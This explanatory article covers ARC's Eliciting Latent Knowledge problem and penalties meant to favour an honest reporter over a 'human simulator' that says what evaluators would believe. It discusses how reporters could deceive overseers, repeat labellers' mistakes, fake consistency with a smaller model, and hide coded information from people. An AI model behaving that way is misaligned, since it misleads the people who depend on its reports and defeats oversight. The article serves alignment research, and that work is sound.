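# Training honest reporters that do not rely on predicted observations: penalties and detectors

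## The predictor, the reporter and two ways of answering

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of training a machine-learning model to report what it knows about things its developers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, named the problem and gave it its usual form in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two models. The predictor learns to forecast what cameras and other sensors will record. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language, such as whether an object is still in a room.

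A reporter can succeed in training in two ways. It can translate the predictor's model of the world into answers, or it can answer as a person watching the predicted video would. As long as the video shows what really happened, nobody can tell from the answers which method the reporter uses. Much of the research on ELK therefore concerns how a reporter arrives at an answer. Some researchers add training penalties to discourage imitating the viewer, and others build detectors to find such imitation in a trained network.

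### The SmartVault

The running example in ARC's report is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves with a vast array of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to combine the actuators against a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them. The central part of that system is the predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. These predicted videos are the predicted observations. People judge such videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure runs through many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video looks best.

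This works without anyone understanding the actions, which is both the appeal of the design and its weakness. The search ranks plans by how the video looks, so a plan that stops the robber ranks high, but so does one that puts a convincing fake on the pedestal or makes the camera show a picture of the diamond while the real one is stolen.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them, but they do not want to depend on cameras because a sufficiently elaborate plan may fool all the sensors at once. They also dislike the idea of the owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system.

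Their alternative starts from what the predictor must compute to make its forecasts. Suppose a robber is going to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image. Its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere, or the forecast would have been different. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. ARC does not formally define knowledge, but one of its informal criteria, a fairly concrete one, is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and the model predicts better because of it. If people could access that feature by asking "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without having to understand how the tampering worked.

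So the developers attach a reporter to the predictor and train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. For instance, they might let the vault be run by a weak AI whose plans a person can follow from start to finish and whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for anyone to follow.

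### What each reporter computes

To say exactly how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a map of uncertain quantities. Each quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Every node comes with the probabilities of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it. A small net might run from "a robber enters" to "the robber covers the lens" to "the camera shows a diamond". Following the arrows is easy, because the predictor can start at the top and draw a value for each node in turn. Working backward from what the camera shows to the combination of unseen events that would best explain it is called inference, and it can take an enormous amount of computation.

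The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, which it has been given. It then infers a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes and uses it to predict the second part of the video. Some nodes may stand for things like "the diamond is in the room" and others for the voltage on a particular wire. In this story, the people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one, with the nodes that people use.

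The *direct translator* is the reporter that developers want. It takes the distribution the predictor has already inferred and applies a function to it for each human concept in the question. Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is at that point. The function finds the diamond among these points and selects the human description that fits its location. The reporter then answers as a person who knew the facts would. This computation does not depend on what the video looks like.

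The *human simulator* takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part from the predictor. It enters them into the human net as if a person had just watched the whole recording. It then does inference in that net to work out what the person would conclude about the unseen events, and answers accordingly. The report says that it fills in what the human *would* believe, unlike the direct translator, which fills in what the human *should* believe.

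An appendix to the report gives a numerical example of how much the direct translator's and human simulator's answers can differ. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some innocuous-looking property of the vault's actions, perhaps repeated access to one location in memory, is the first step towards corrupting the camera. For plans with this property, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence. A human sees the same property, attaches no importance to it and puts both chances at 1%. If the predicted video shows the diamond in its place, either tampering or a successful defence would explain it. The human considers these explanations equally likely, so the human simulator gives a probability of about one half that the diamond is safe. The direct translator uses the predictor's probabilities and gives about 2%.

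Christiano and colleagues also write out both computations exactly for a toy world, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the changing counts by a short list of objects that move, flicker or decay. When asked whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. The human simulator reduces each history to its counts and then infers, as a human would, which objects could have produced them.

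What happens in training? The answers to the question "Is the diamond in the room?" come out as follows.

| What happens in the vault | Predicted video | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber rigs the camera, then takes it | Diamond | None, because people cannot tell | No | Yes |

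Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Only situations like those in the first two rows have trustworthy labels, and in those both reporters agree with the labels, so their loss is identical. The data therefore don't favor either reporter, and the owner finds out which one he has when a plan like the one in the last row comes up.

Any training set fits infinitely many arbitrary rules, such as answering accurately until 2022 and then saying "banana". ARC sets such rules aside because it expects ordinary training methods to avoid them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows a single coherent rule throughout, and that rule describes how the labels were produced.

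### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the people who label the data make no mistakes. Suppose that in one training example the robber swaps the diamond for a good fake, and the labeller misses the swap and writes down that the diamond is safe. The human simulator misses the swap too, so its answer matches the label. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and gets a higher loss. Errors like this break the tie between the two reporters in favour of the human simulator, which is the wrong one.

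The damage comes from predictable errors. Neither reporter can anticipate a random slip of a labeller's finger, so it penalises both equally. But a model of people can reproduce a mistake that follows from what people can see and how they think.

Christiano and colleagues reckon that how rare such errors must be depends on how many examples the reporter needs. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, but if it needs a billion, the rate has to be near one in a billion. They suggest several ways to make errors this rare. Developers could penalise the reporter only for answers that are unambiguously worse than some alternative. They could train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, so that the labeller abstains when in doubt. They could also look for the few examples that have an outsized influence on the reporter, then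 carefully recheck or discard them.

A sceptical reader might not want to rely too heavily on the critic. ARC itself concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to persuade a person to doubt anything, so the critic must already be trustworthy.

ARC gives priority to the tie between the two ways of answering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier discussed much the same failure, put more emphasis on data quality. Christiano and colleagues reply that perfect labels would not break the tie, and that a training method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also favour it on data with a few errors. The number of errors the method could tolerate would depend on how strongly it favoured the direct translator.

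### A penalty on the computation

ARC considered several schemes for collecting data that would favor an honest reporter over one that simulates a human observer. In one scheme, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. The operator's label is correct, and a reporter that simulates this observer gets it wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred, gets it right, so the data does not rule it out. That reporter still fails when the vault's AI finds a weakness that rests on physics no human understands. AI assistants that teach people more physics would reduce the number of such weaknesses but not eliminate them, because training assistants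 that can explain everything the predictor has learned may take far more resources than training the predictor did.

After the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC wrote that better data alone would probably not be enough. It suspected that the loss needs a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

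Such a term is called a regulariser, or penalty, and all the penalties in ARC's report enter the training in the same form:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The answer loss measures disagreement with the labels. The penalty measures how the reporter produced the answer, for example how long the computation took or how late in the predictor's computation the reporter read its inputs. λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty relative to the answer loss. With perfect labels, the answer loss is the same for both reporters, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss for any positive λ.

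With imperfect labels λ begins to matter, and a little algebra shows how. Let every disagreement with a label cost 1, and let ε be the share of training questions with a mistaken label that the human simulator reproduces. Write T for the direct translator's average penalty and S for the human simulator's. The direct translator's total is ε + λT and the human simulator's is λS, so training prefers the direct translator when

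λ(S − T) > ε

As an invented example, if the direct translator needs 100 steps, the human simulator needs 300, and one label in 10,000 is wrong in a predictable way, then any λ above half a millionth is large enough. But λ can also be too large, because a heavy penalty favours reporters that do no computation. A reporter that always says yes, with no computation, and disagrees with a fifth of the labels would beat the direct translator once λ went above about 0.002. That still leaves a wide range of workable values. If S is smaller than T, however, no positive λ satisfies the inequality, and a larger λ only increases the human simulator's advantage. Whether the penalty works therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is really larger for the human simulator.

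### One counterexample is enough

ARC settles that question with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in some detail, including how the predictor works inside and how people label the data. The builder says which reporter the strategy should find in that world, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that would do at least as well in training. The builder can still argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that the strategy would find the right reporter. If neither argument holds, the strategy fails and the builder must propose a new one.

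The breaker's world has to be possible, but it need not be likely. Real networks are messier than Bayes nets, but a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is neither illogical nor physically impossible, so a strategy that fails on it has failed the test. The failure must also be clear-cut. Christiano and colleagues require that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and that it knows the answer is wrong in the sense described above. A wrong answer about whether someone has swapped a diamond for a fake qualifies, but an answer about whether a diamond is still the same after someone has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years does not, since people could reasonably disagree about it.

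ARC holds training methods to this standard because methods that work on today's systems may stop working soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to find replacements. The standard is also practical, because working out a counterexample on paper takes far less time than running an experiment, and the counterexample can involve predictors that nobody can build yet.

The standard gets stricter as the game goes on, because each new strategy must also handle the earlier counterexamples. By the time of the contest, the Alignment Research Center had listed nine features that a new strategy had to handle together, unless its author could show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with one another. For example, the predictor's net may be arbitrarily larger than the human one, the translation between them may be arbitrarily complex, and after successful tampering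 there may be no further action that would reveal it.

A defeat in this game shows that a penalty is not guaranteed to work, but gives very little information about how often it would fail. The contest organisers wrote that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". A penalty with a known counterexample might work on every network trained in the next ten years, or on none of them. ARC does not treat defeated penalties as worthless. Asked what they would do if handed a powerful AI tomorrow, Christiano and colleagues say they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any one of the reporters flagged tampering.

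### The impossibility theorem of 2026

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved the tie between the two reporters as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They restate the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra kinds of node. Circles stand for facts about the environment, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the score the agent receives in training. An arrow from a node into a square means that the agent has that node's information when it decides.

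Their example is an AI weather reporter that receives a question and a report of three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), and gives an answer. Whether the sun was shining affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to each of them. But the report does not record sunshine and the developers have no other access to it, so they cannot check an answer about sunshine against the truth. The diagram therefore has no arrow directly from sunshine to the training score.

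Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from changes in circumstances to policies. A change might be that reports start to come in from hotter countries, or that the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each answer for each possible input. They call the agent robustly capable if its policy under every change is the best possible one by the training score. A robustly capable weather reporter whose score depends on the actual wind would stop repeating "no wind" on learning that the gauge had jammed, and would guess from the other measurements.

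They define honesty relative to the agent's own model of the world. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if and only if that model, given what the agent observes, assigns no other value of Y a higher probability. Suppose a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time. When the referee passes on one of the linesman's mistaken calls, the referee is honest but wrong. Under this definition, an honest agent must give its best guess but need not say how confident it is.

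In training, an evaluator scores the agent by comparing the agent's answer with the evaluator's own best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, which is the human simulator with the human replaced by any process that assigns scores. One theorem gives the most severe form of ARC's point about labelling errors. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then under some technical conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns the best score.

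The impossibility theorem itself concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but makes them in some circumstances outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training circumstances, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two possible goals, saying what is most probably true and saying what the evaluator will think. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, because the evaluator is always right there. An agent that perfectly predicts the evaluator's opinion everywhere therefore gets the highest possible training score, and a strategy that does not distinguish between top scorers may return it. Outside training, the evaluator is wrong in some circumstance, and this agent is wrong there too. This can happen in ordinary tasks. In another of the paper's examples, an engineer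 labels snippets of code as correct or faulty and gets every one right. The agent then meets code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice, and its training has not determined whether it should predict faults or the engineer's labels.

This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference. If a strategy is indifferent between two agents, it follows quickly that it may return the worse one. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. It is compatible with training nearly always producing the honest agent, even if nobody can prove that it will. Friedl and colleagues add a precise statement of the premise to the informal argument of 2021, which lets us check which remedies the premise covers.

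Penalties on internal computation, if they work, fall outside the result. The formal agent is only a map from circumstances to policies, so two networks that give the same answers to every input in every circumstance count as one agent, even if one takes ten steps and the other ten million. The framework therefore doesn't include the quantity that a computation penalty measures. The abstract of Friedl and colleagues' paper limits the result to feedback-based strategies that depend "only on agent behaviour". The title omits this restriction, so someone who read only the title would expect a much stronger result than the one proved.

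The direct translator and the human simulator, however, count as different agents, because they give different answers when the evaluator errs. If a penalty reliably leads training to the direct translator, the strategy is not indifferent between top scorers, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The proviso matters because the paper's appendix defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either of them. If developers add a penalty without good reason to think that it favours the honest agent, their strategy is still indifferent, since for all they know training may produce the simulator. They need an argument that the penalty favours the honest agent over the simulator, and the theorem neither supplies such an argument nor rules one out.

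Penalties can still work when labelling errors are predictable, but under narrower conditions. The theorem on learnable mistakes applies to every agent that gets the best possible training score. A reporter that tells the truth about a mislabelled example scores lower, so it is not robustly capable in the paper's sense and the theorem does not apply to it. The regularised loss can select such a reporter as long as λ(S − T) exceeds ε, but developers must accept that it fits its labels a little less well than it could.

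The theorem also differs from the case that ARC worries about most, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Translation is then trivial, because both have a node for sunshine. In the SmartVault, the predictor may have no node for "diamond", and the direct translator may have to do a lot of work to identify a diamond from the predictor's variables. That work counts towards T, but the theorem gives no way to calculate how much is needed.

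## Penalising long computation

A viewer's belief about whether the diamond is in the room depends on what they believe about the camera, the robber and the lock. So the human simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even a simple question. The direct translator can skip most of this work by reusing inference the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter for the time it takes to answer, or capping that time.

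### The speed penalty step by step

The report gives the penalty as a short piece of pseudocode. For each training example, it amounts to this:

1. Draw a recording from the dataset, with the first part of the video, the actions and the second part.
2. Have a person pose a question about it that people can answer without ambiguity.
3. Draw one possible state of the world from the distribution that the predictor has inferred.
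4. Start a clock, let the reporter answer the question from that state, and stop the clock.
5. Have the person score the answer, with a loss of 0 for a good one.
6. Add λ times the elapsed time to the loss (the pseudocode sets λ to 0.1) and adjust the reporter to lower the total.

The clock is only an illustration. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and a clock reading does not make that possible. Christiano and colleagues would instead calculate the computation time from the reporter's architecture and the input, which gives a quantity that gradient descent can use.

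The reporter's parameters must also control how long it runs. A standard neural network performs the same number of multiplications for every input of a given size, so the penalty would be constant and would not affect training. But suppose that a reporter has 50 layers and its parameters set the probability that it stops after each one. If that probability is one half, the reporter uses two layers on average, and if it is one tenth, the reporter uses about ten. The average changes smoothly with the parameters, so training can reduce it.

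### Short programs and fast programs

Christiano and colleagues also considered a penalty on complexity, which measures how much information it takes to specify the reporter. Their pseudocode adds up the squares of the reporter's parameters, though they say this is probably not the most realistic way to do it. Other common ways to keep a network simple, such as stopping the training early, would serve the same purpose.

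The argument for this penalty sounds much like the argument about speed. A human simulator has to contain the entire human model, including its concepts and their relationships, and a procedure for inference, while a direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. The gap looks even wider if developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether a certain place contains a diamond, because the translator then needs only a few definitions but the simulator still needs most of the human model. A trustworthy answer to that one question would be useful because developers could then train a general reporter that has to agree with the narrow one.

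However, the definitions can get longer without limit. Suppose the predictor describes the world in terms of low-level physics and the question is how many people are in the room. The definition of a person may be manageable if the predictor works with rigid bodies, but it gets longer with molecules, longer again with atoms, and longer still with fields. The simulator's length depends only on the human model, so it stays the same, and the translator eventually becomes more complex than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not particularly realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But existing neural networks already look complicated enough that a translation could be very long.

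A time penalty seems at first to fail in the same way. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may require looking at a great many of them, which is slow even if the work at each node is trivial.

However, a time penalty is more promising than a complexity penalty, because the direct translator's saving may grow along with the predictor. Under a complexity penalty, the direct translator saves at most the length of the human model, which is fixed. A time penalty instead lets it save the time that inference in the human model would take, and inference can use as much computing time as is available. A human simulator that tries its best to work out what a person should conclude will spend more time on it as computers get faster.

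### If the inference is easy

The essay *Musings on the Speed Prior* (a speed prior is a built-in preference for fast programs) interprets the report as optimistic about penalising computation time. That optimism is conditional. Christiano and colleagues say they can't rule out a clever dataset on which the direct translator has a large enough speed advantage, but they don't have one.

The counterexample is a world in which the training questions do not require difficult inference. If a reporter could do exact inference in the human net, the simulator would need a fixed amount of computation, and direct translation would need more if the predictor were large enough. Some problems, such as recovering a message from a well-encrypted text, can't be solved with any realistic amount of computation, so exact inference can't always be feasible. But the simulator may never have to solve such problems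 in training. The predictor probably can't decrypt the message either, so the direct translator has nothing to look up and both reporters fail on the question.

A useful training question would have to meet three conditions. People must be able to label it correctly, the predictor must have worked out the answer while making its forecast, and the simulator must need a lot of computation to reach the same answer. Encryption shows how hard it is to meet all three. An operator who types a message and then encrypts it can label a question about the message from memory, while someone who sees only the encrypted text would need an astronomically long time to answer. This meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because the predictor does not have the key either and would need just as long to work out the answer.

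Even with such questions in the training set, the penalty would favour the direct translator only if it saved more time than any other change to the human simulator. A rough rule of thumb, for example, might save more by getting the hard questions right without any real inference. Christiano and colleagues leave this problem to further research, but say that this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than the earlier ones.

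### Matching cells in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues check these claims in the Game of Life, where the predictor models cells and people see only the number of live cells in each block. One type of object people recognise, D, has five cells and moves diagonally. If a D is at location (4, 10) at step 30, people expect it at (5, 11) at step 34.

To answer a question about a D, the direct translator only has to match five cells in each possible history, which takes almost no time. Christiano and colleagues then consider larger objects, up to enormous spaceships. The translator must compare every cell in the pattern, so its time grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator works from the counts instead. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects grow, so the simulator's time grows more slowly than the number of cells.

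Suppose, for example, that human inference takes a billion steps however large the object is, and that matching takes one step per cell. For an object of a million cells, the direct translator is a thousand times faster than the human simulator, so the penalty selects the direct translator, as intended. For an object of a trillion cells, the direct translator is a thousand times slower, so the penalty selects the human simulator.

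The complexity penalty fails in the same world. The translator has to store the whole pattern for each type of object, while the simulator stores only rules about how objects behave, such as how fast they move and what they decay into. A few such rules may describe a spaceship of any size.

This analysis depends heavily on Christiano and colleagues' assumption that extracting the observations from a history of cells takes little computation. But counting the live cells in a block requires looking at every cell in it, so a simulator that did its own counting would also take time proportional to the number of cells, and would lose most of its advantage. The assumption makes sense if the predictor already computes the counts for its forecast, because the simulator can then read them without recomputing them. The counterexample therefore works against a penalty on the reporter's own computation,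 but it would need to be re-examined if the penalty also covered the predictor's computation.

The translator could save time by checking only a random sample of the cells, which would often be enough to recognise a large object. But a single misplaced cell can make a pattern in the Game of Life fall apart, so the translator would sometimes report that a spaceship works when it is broken.

### What counts as knowing

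The amount of computation direct translation needs also depends on how much the translator has to report. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that if the correct translation can require unlimited computation, ELK is intractable, because no practical training process could find that translation. He distinguished three levels of difficulty according to what counts as the predictor's knowledge.

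At the hardest level, the predictor counts as knowing everything someone could infer from its internal state. If it knows how a row of dominoes is set up, it also counts as knowing how they will fall, even if it never computed the fall. The reporter then has to do reasoning the predictor never did, with no limit on how much. A time penalty is badly suited to this level, because the argument for it relies on the translator reusing work the predictor has already done.

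The middle level covers only knowledge that someone could get out of the predictor with reasonable effort. Demski's comparison is with a person who owns a book that explains a very fast sorting algorithm. In a practical sense, this person knows how to write the algorithm, because he can look it up. If the book is encrypted, he doesn't. To make this precise, Demski considers programs that read a complete record of the predictor's computation and output whether they can decide a fact and, if so, what the answer is. Whenever such a program says that it can decide, it has to be right. If k is the program's length and t is its running time, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the fact when

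k + log t < L

Smaller values of L mean that the knowledge is easier to get at. L combines the two penalties, but the logarithm makes the penalty on time very weak. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time raises L by as much as adding one bit to the program. A translator that takes a billion times as long as the human simulator can therefore have the same L if it is about 30 bits shorter. ARC's speed penalty is proportional to time, so it would penalise this translator a billion times as much as the simulator. A fact can thus be quite accessible by Demski's measure while the speed penalty still selects the simulator. Demski also points out that a program can be easy to run but very hard to find.

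At the easiest level, the predictor must also know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions about water all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer questions as a chemist would, but the person doesn't know that. If such cases don't count as knowledge, the reporter has less to find, and it may be possible to limit how hard the search is. Demski suggests that solving this level could be enough to prevent deception, since a system can deceive only if it knows that it could tell the truth. He has no formal definition of this level.

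Christiano replied that the direct translator may be arbitrarily complex, but perhaps not relative to the predictor. For instance, it might always be a thousandth as complex. Training such a translator would be tractable, but the time penalty would still fail. If translation involves a thousandth of the nodes in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, it still involves ten billion, and that number grows with the predictor while the human net stays the same size.

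### Comparing answers about different inputs

If developers cannot limit the computation the direct translator needs, they can try to increase the amount the human simulator needs. The simulator handles each input separately, giving the answer a person would find most convincing, so its answers to different inputs may be inconsistent. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and produce nearly the same video, but people can see the tampering in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious, even though each answer seems fine on its own.

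Sam Marks won a prize for a version of this idea in a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) illustrates the idea with a series of robberies in which the robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery and half as long in each one after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost the same event, so the direct translator describes them in almost the same way. The human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine, then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth.

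Developers could penalise such jumps if they could recognise when the world has changed only a little. Marks's idea also requires the predictor's internal state to change only a little, but it might not. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting the word "not" into a sentence greatly changes its meaning while barely changing the text. With such a predictor, the direct translator's answers jump as well, and a human simulator may pass the test more easily.

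Christiano and colleagues describe a more general check. Developers choose a quantity they can express in plain language and list its possible values. They run the predictor on many inputs, ask the reporter each time which value fits best, and count how often it picks each value. A person then judges how implausible the resulting distribution is, and the developers use that judgment as the penalty.

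The hope is that honesty would be the way to pass such checks with the least computation. The report compares this with a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing answer, but two provers who cannot communicate need answers that agree whatever question each of them gets, and in general they cannot find such answers even in exponential time. A reporter answering questions about one input is in a similar position if it doesn't know which other inputs the developers will compare with that one. Truthful answers would be consistent without any coordination because they describe the same world.

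### A correlation that should not be there

An example in the report's appendix shows how a check of this kind could expose the human simulator, using the numbers from the earlier example of camera tampering. When the vault's plans have the innocuous-looking property, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, while a person assigns 1% to each.

The earlier example had one predicted video and one answer. Here the developers ask the reporter about many inputs with property X and count how often it says each event happened. If the predictor and the person both treat the two events as independent, the probabilities are as follows.

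| Given X | Person's expectation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering and successful defence | 0.01% | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Tampering only | 0.99% | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Successful defence only | 0.99% | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Neither | 98.01% | 50.49% | 50.49% |
| Diamond looks safe (sum of the first three) | 1.99% | 49.51% | 49.51% |

The direct translator passes on the predictor's probabilities. The human simulator takes only the videos from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in 49.51% of its cases too. It then divides these cases as a person would, in the ratio 0.01 for both events together to 0.99 for tampering alone to 0.99 for a successful defence alone. As a result, it reports tampering and a successful defence in about 25% of the inputs each. If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6% of the inputs, but it does so in only 0.25%. The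 direct translator reports both in 0.49%, exactly the rate expected if the events are independent.

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's probability of both events, but this is the probability among inputs where the diamond looks safe. Only about half of the inputs with property X are like this, so the overall probability is about 0.25%. The omission looks like a slip, since they multiply by one half in the same appendix to get the 25% chance of tampering. The correction slightly helps the argument, because 0.25% is even further from the 6% that independence would give.

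The negative correlation arises because the diamond looks safe about 25 times as often as the person expects. In the simulator's answers, tampering, a successful defence and both together are therefore each about 25 times as likely as the person expects. If tampering and a successful defence were still independent, both together would be about 625 (25 × 25) times as likely. When the diamond looks safe less often than the person expects, the same arithmetic gives a positive correlation. Developers can find out which case applies by asking the reporter four yes-or-no questions on many inputs: whether the plan has property X, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. They then penalise whichever correlation a human simulator would produce.

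Real events may not be independent. For example, the vault may have the resources to tamper with the camera or fight off the robber, but not both. Christiano and colleagues say that the human simulator will still show the stronger negative correlation whenever the diamond looks safe more often than people expect.

An honest reporter's answers can be more strongly correlated than a simulator's, and so receive a larger penalty. Suppose that, given X, the predictor assigns a 25% chance to tampering, a 25% chance to a successful defence, and no chance to both happening together. The honest reporter then never reports both. A simulator of a person who believes the events are independent reports each in about 25% of inputs and both in about 0.25%, so the honest reporter's answers have the slightly stronger correlation. Checking for suspicious correlations therefore needs people who can tell a suspicious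 pattern from a real fact about the vault that they did not know.

### Cheating with a smaller model

A human simulator could also change its answers to pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. Usually several consistent stories fit the same evidence, and people choose between them partly by preferring simple explanations that have worked before.

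To pass the correlation check, the bad reporter starts with the human simulator's answers. It searches for a property X of the current input and two other facts that would show a suspicious correlation given X. It then shifts its probabilities in the opposite direction without changing its answers about the video. It repeats this for other properties and facts until the gain on the consistency check outweighs the loss from departing from the most human-like answers.

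In the vault, the reporter could claim that tampering happened in 28.9% of the inputs with property X, that a successful defence also happened in 28.9%, and that both happened in 8.4%. The diamond would still look safe in 49.5% of these inputs, and the correlation between tampering and successful defence would be exactly zero. But the reporter would say that the diamond was safe in 29% of these inputs, whereas the predictor's figure is 1%.

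This could take less computation than telling the truth, since most of the extra work depends only on the human model and becomes negligible when the predictor is large enough. The exception is determining in which direction the person's expectations are wrong. The reporter might do this by running the full predictor on several inputs with property X, but that would take a great deal of computation and might remove the advantage of cheating.

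A model of intermediate size would avoid this problem. Suppose the human net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If the intermediate model understands a little more than people do, the errors it finds in their expectations are likely to be real. Suppose also that the computation needed to use a model is proportional to its size. Running the intermediate model a million times then takes 2 million N. If direct translation requires looking at just one in a thousand of the predictor's nodes, it takes a billion N, which is 500 times as much.

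The bad reporter could even seem more consistent than the direct translator. People's expectations contain systematic errors, so a truthful account will sometimes seem odd to them, while a reporter that invents its account can fit it to what they expect. Christiano and colleagues write that they have very little idea whether this makes the approach unworkable.

The contest entries had a similar problem. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible. If simulating a person is much faster than direct translation, this disguised simulation is also faster than direct translation. The organisers were more hopeful about consistency constraints. They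 discussed schemes in which the reporter is rewarded for answers that help a second AI, and can cheat by hiding coded information in answers that people cannot check. Constraints that stop the reporter from inventing each of these answers separately might make the cheating take far more computation.

Christiano and colleagues call their own argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They think it quite possible that some check would give direct translation a large speed advantage, but they have not yet found one or shown that none exists.

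A penalty on computation could help even if it didn't make honesty the best policy. If direct translation were a useful shortcut for a dishonest reporter, that reporter would have to contain a direct translator, which developers could try to extract. One way would be to give a person, assisted by AI systems, the reporter's task of answering questions quickly and acceptably. Training would search for information that helps the person do well, such as a translation of the predictor's concepts and tricks for saving time. Developers could then ask the person to answer honestly, using the translation but not the tricks.

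Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for typical bad reporters to rely on direct translation in this way. The plan also requires the translation to be in a form that a person can use. Producing that form may take more computation than building the translation straight into a reporter, and a scheme that needs too much computation is unlikely to be used for the most capable systems.

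## Penalising reads of late-stage variables

The plain time penalty counts only the reporter's own computation, so it leaves out most of the computation behind a human simulator's answer. The human simulator starts from the predicted video, which the predictor can produce only by finishing its whole computation. The direct translator also reads results from the predictor, but it can use earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalising the reporter for what it reads as well as for what it computes.

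Suppose we list the predictor's variables in the order it computes them, with earlier variables upstream and later ones downstream. The predicted video comes last because it is the predictor's final output. A reporter that answers a question about the diamond from the predicted video is suspicious, since the predictor had to work out what happens to the diamond before it could predict how the diamond would look.

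### Charging for reads

The reporter chooses which of the predictor's activations to read. The penalty counts all the computation the predictor needed to produce those activations, plus the reporter's own computation. Developers apply it to each question separately, so training lowers the average amount of computation per answer.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that simulates events in the order they happen. The direct translator can answer a question about a given moment using only the simulation up to that moment, but the human simulator needs the whole simulation, because a clue may appear at the end of the video. For example, suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips long afterwards. The direct translator can answer that the diamond isn't safe as soon as the predictor has simulated the theft. The human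 simulator has to wait until the predictor has determined whether the screen will rip, because a viewer who never sees it rip will say that the diamond is safe.

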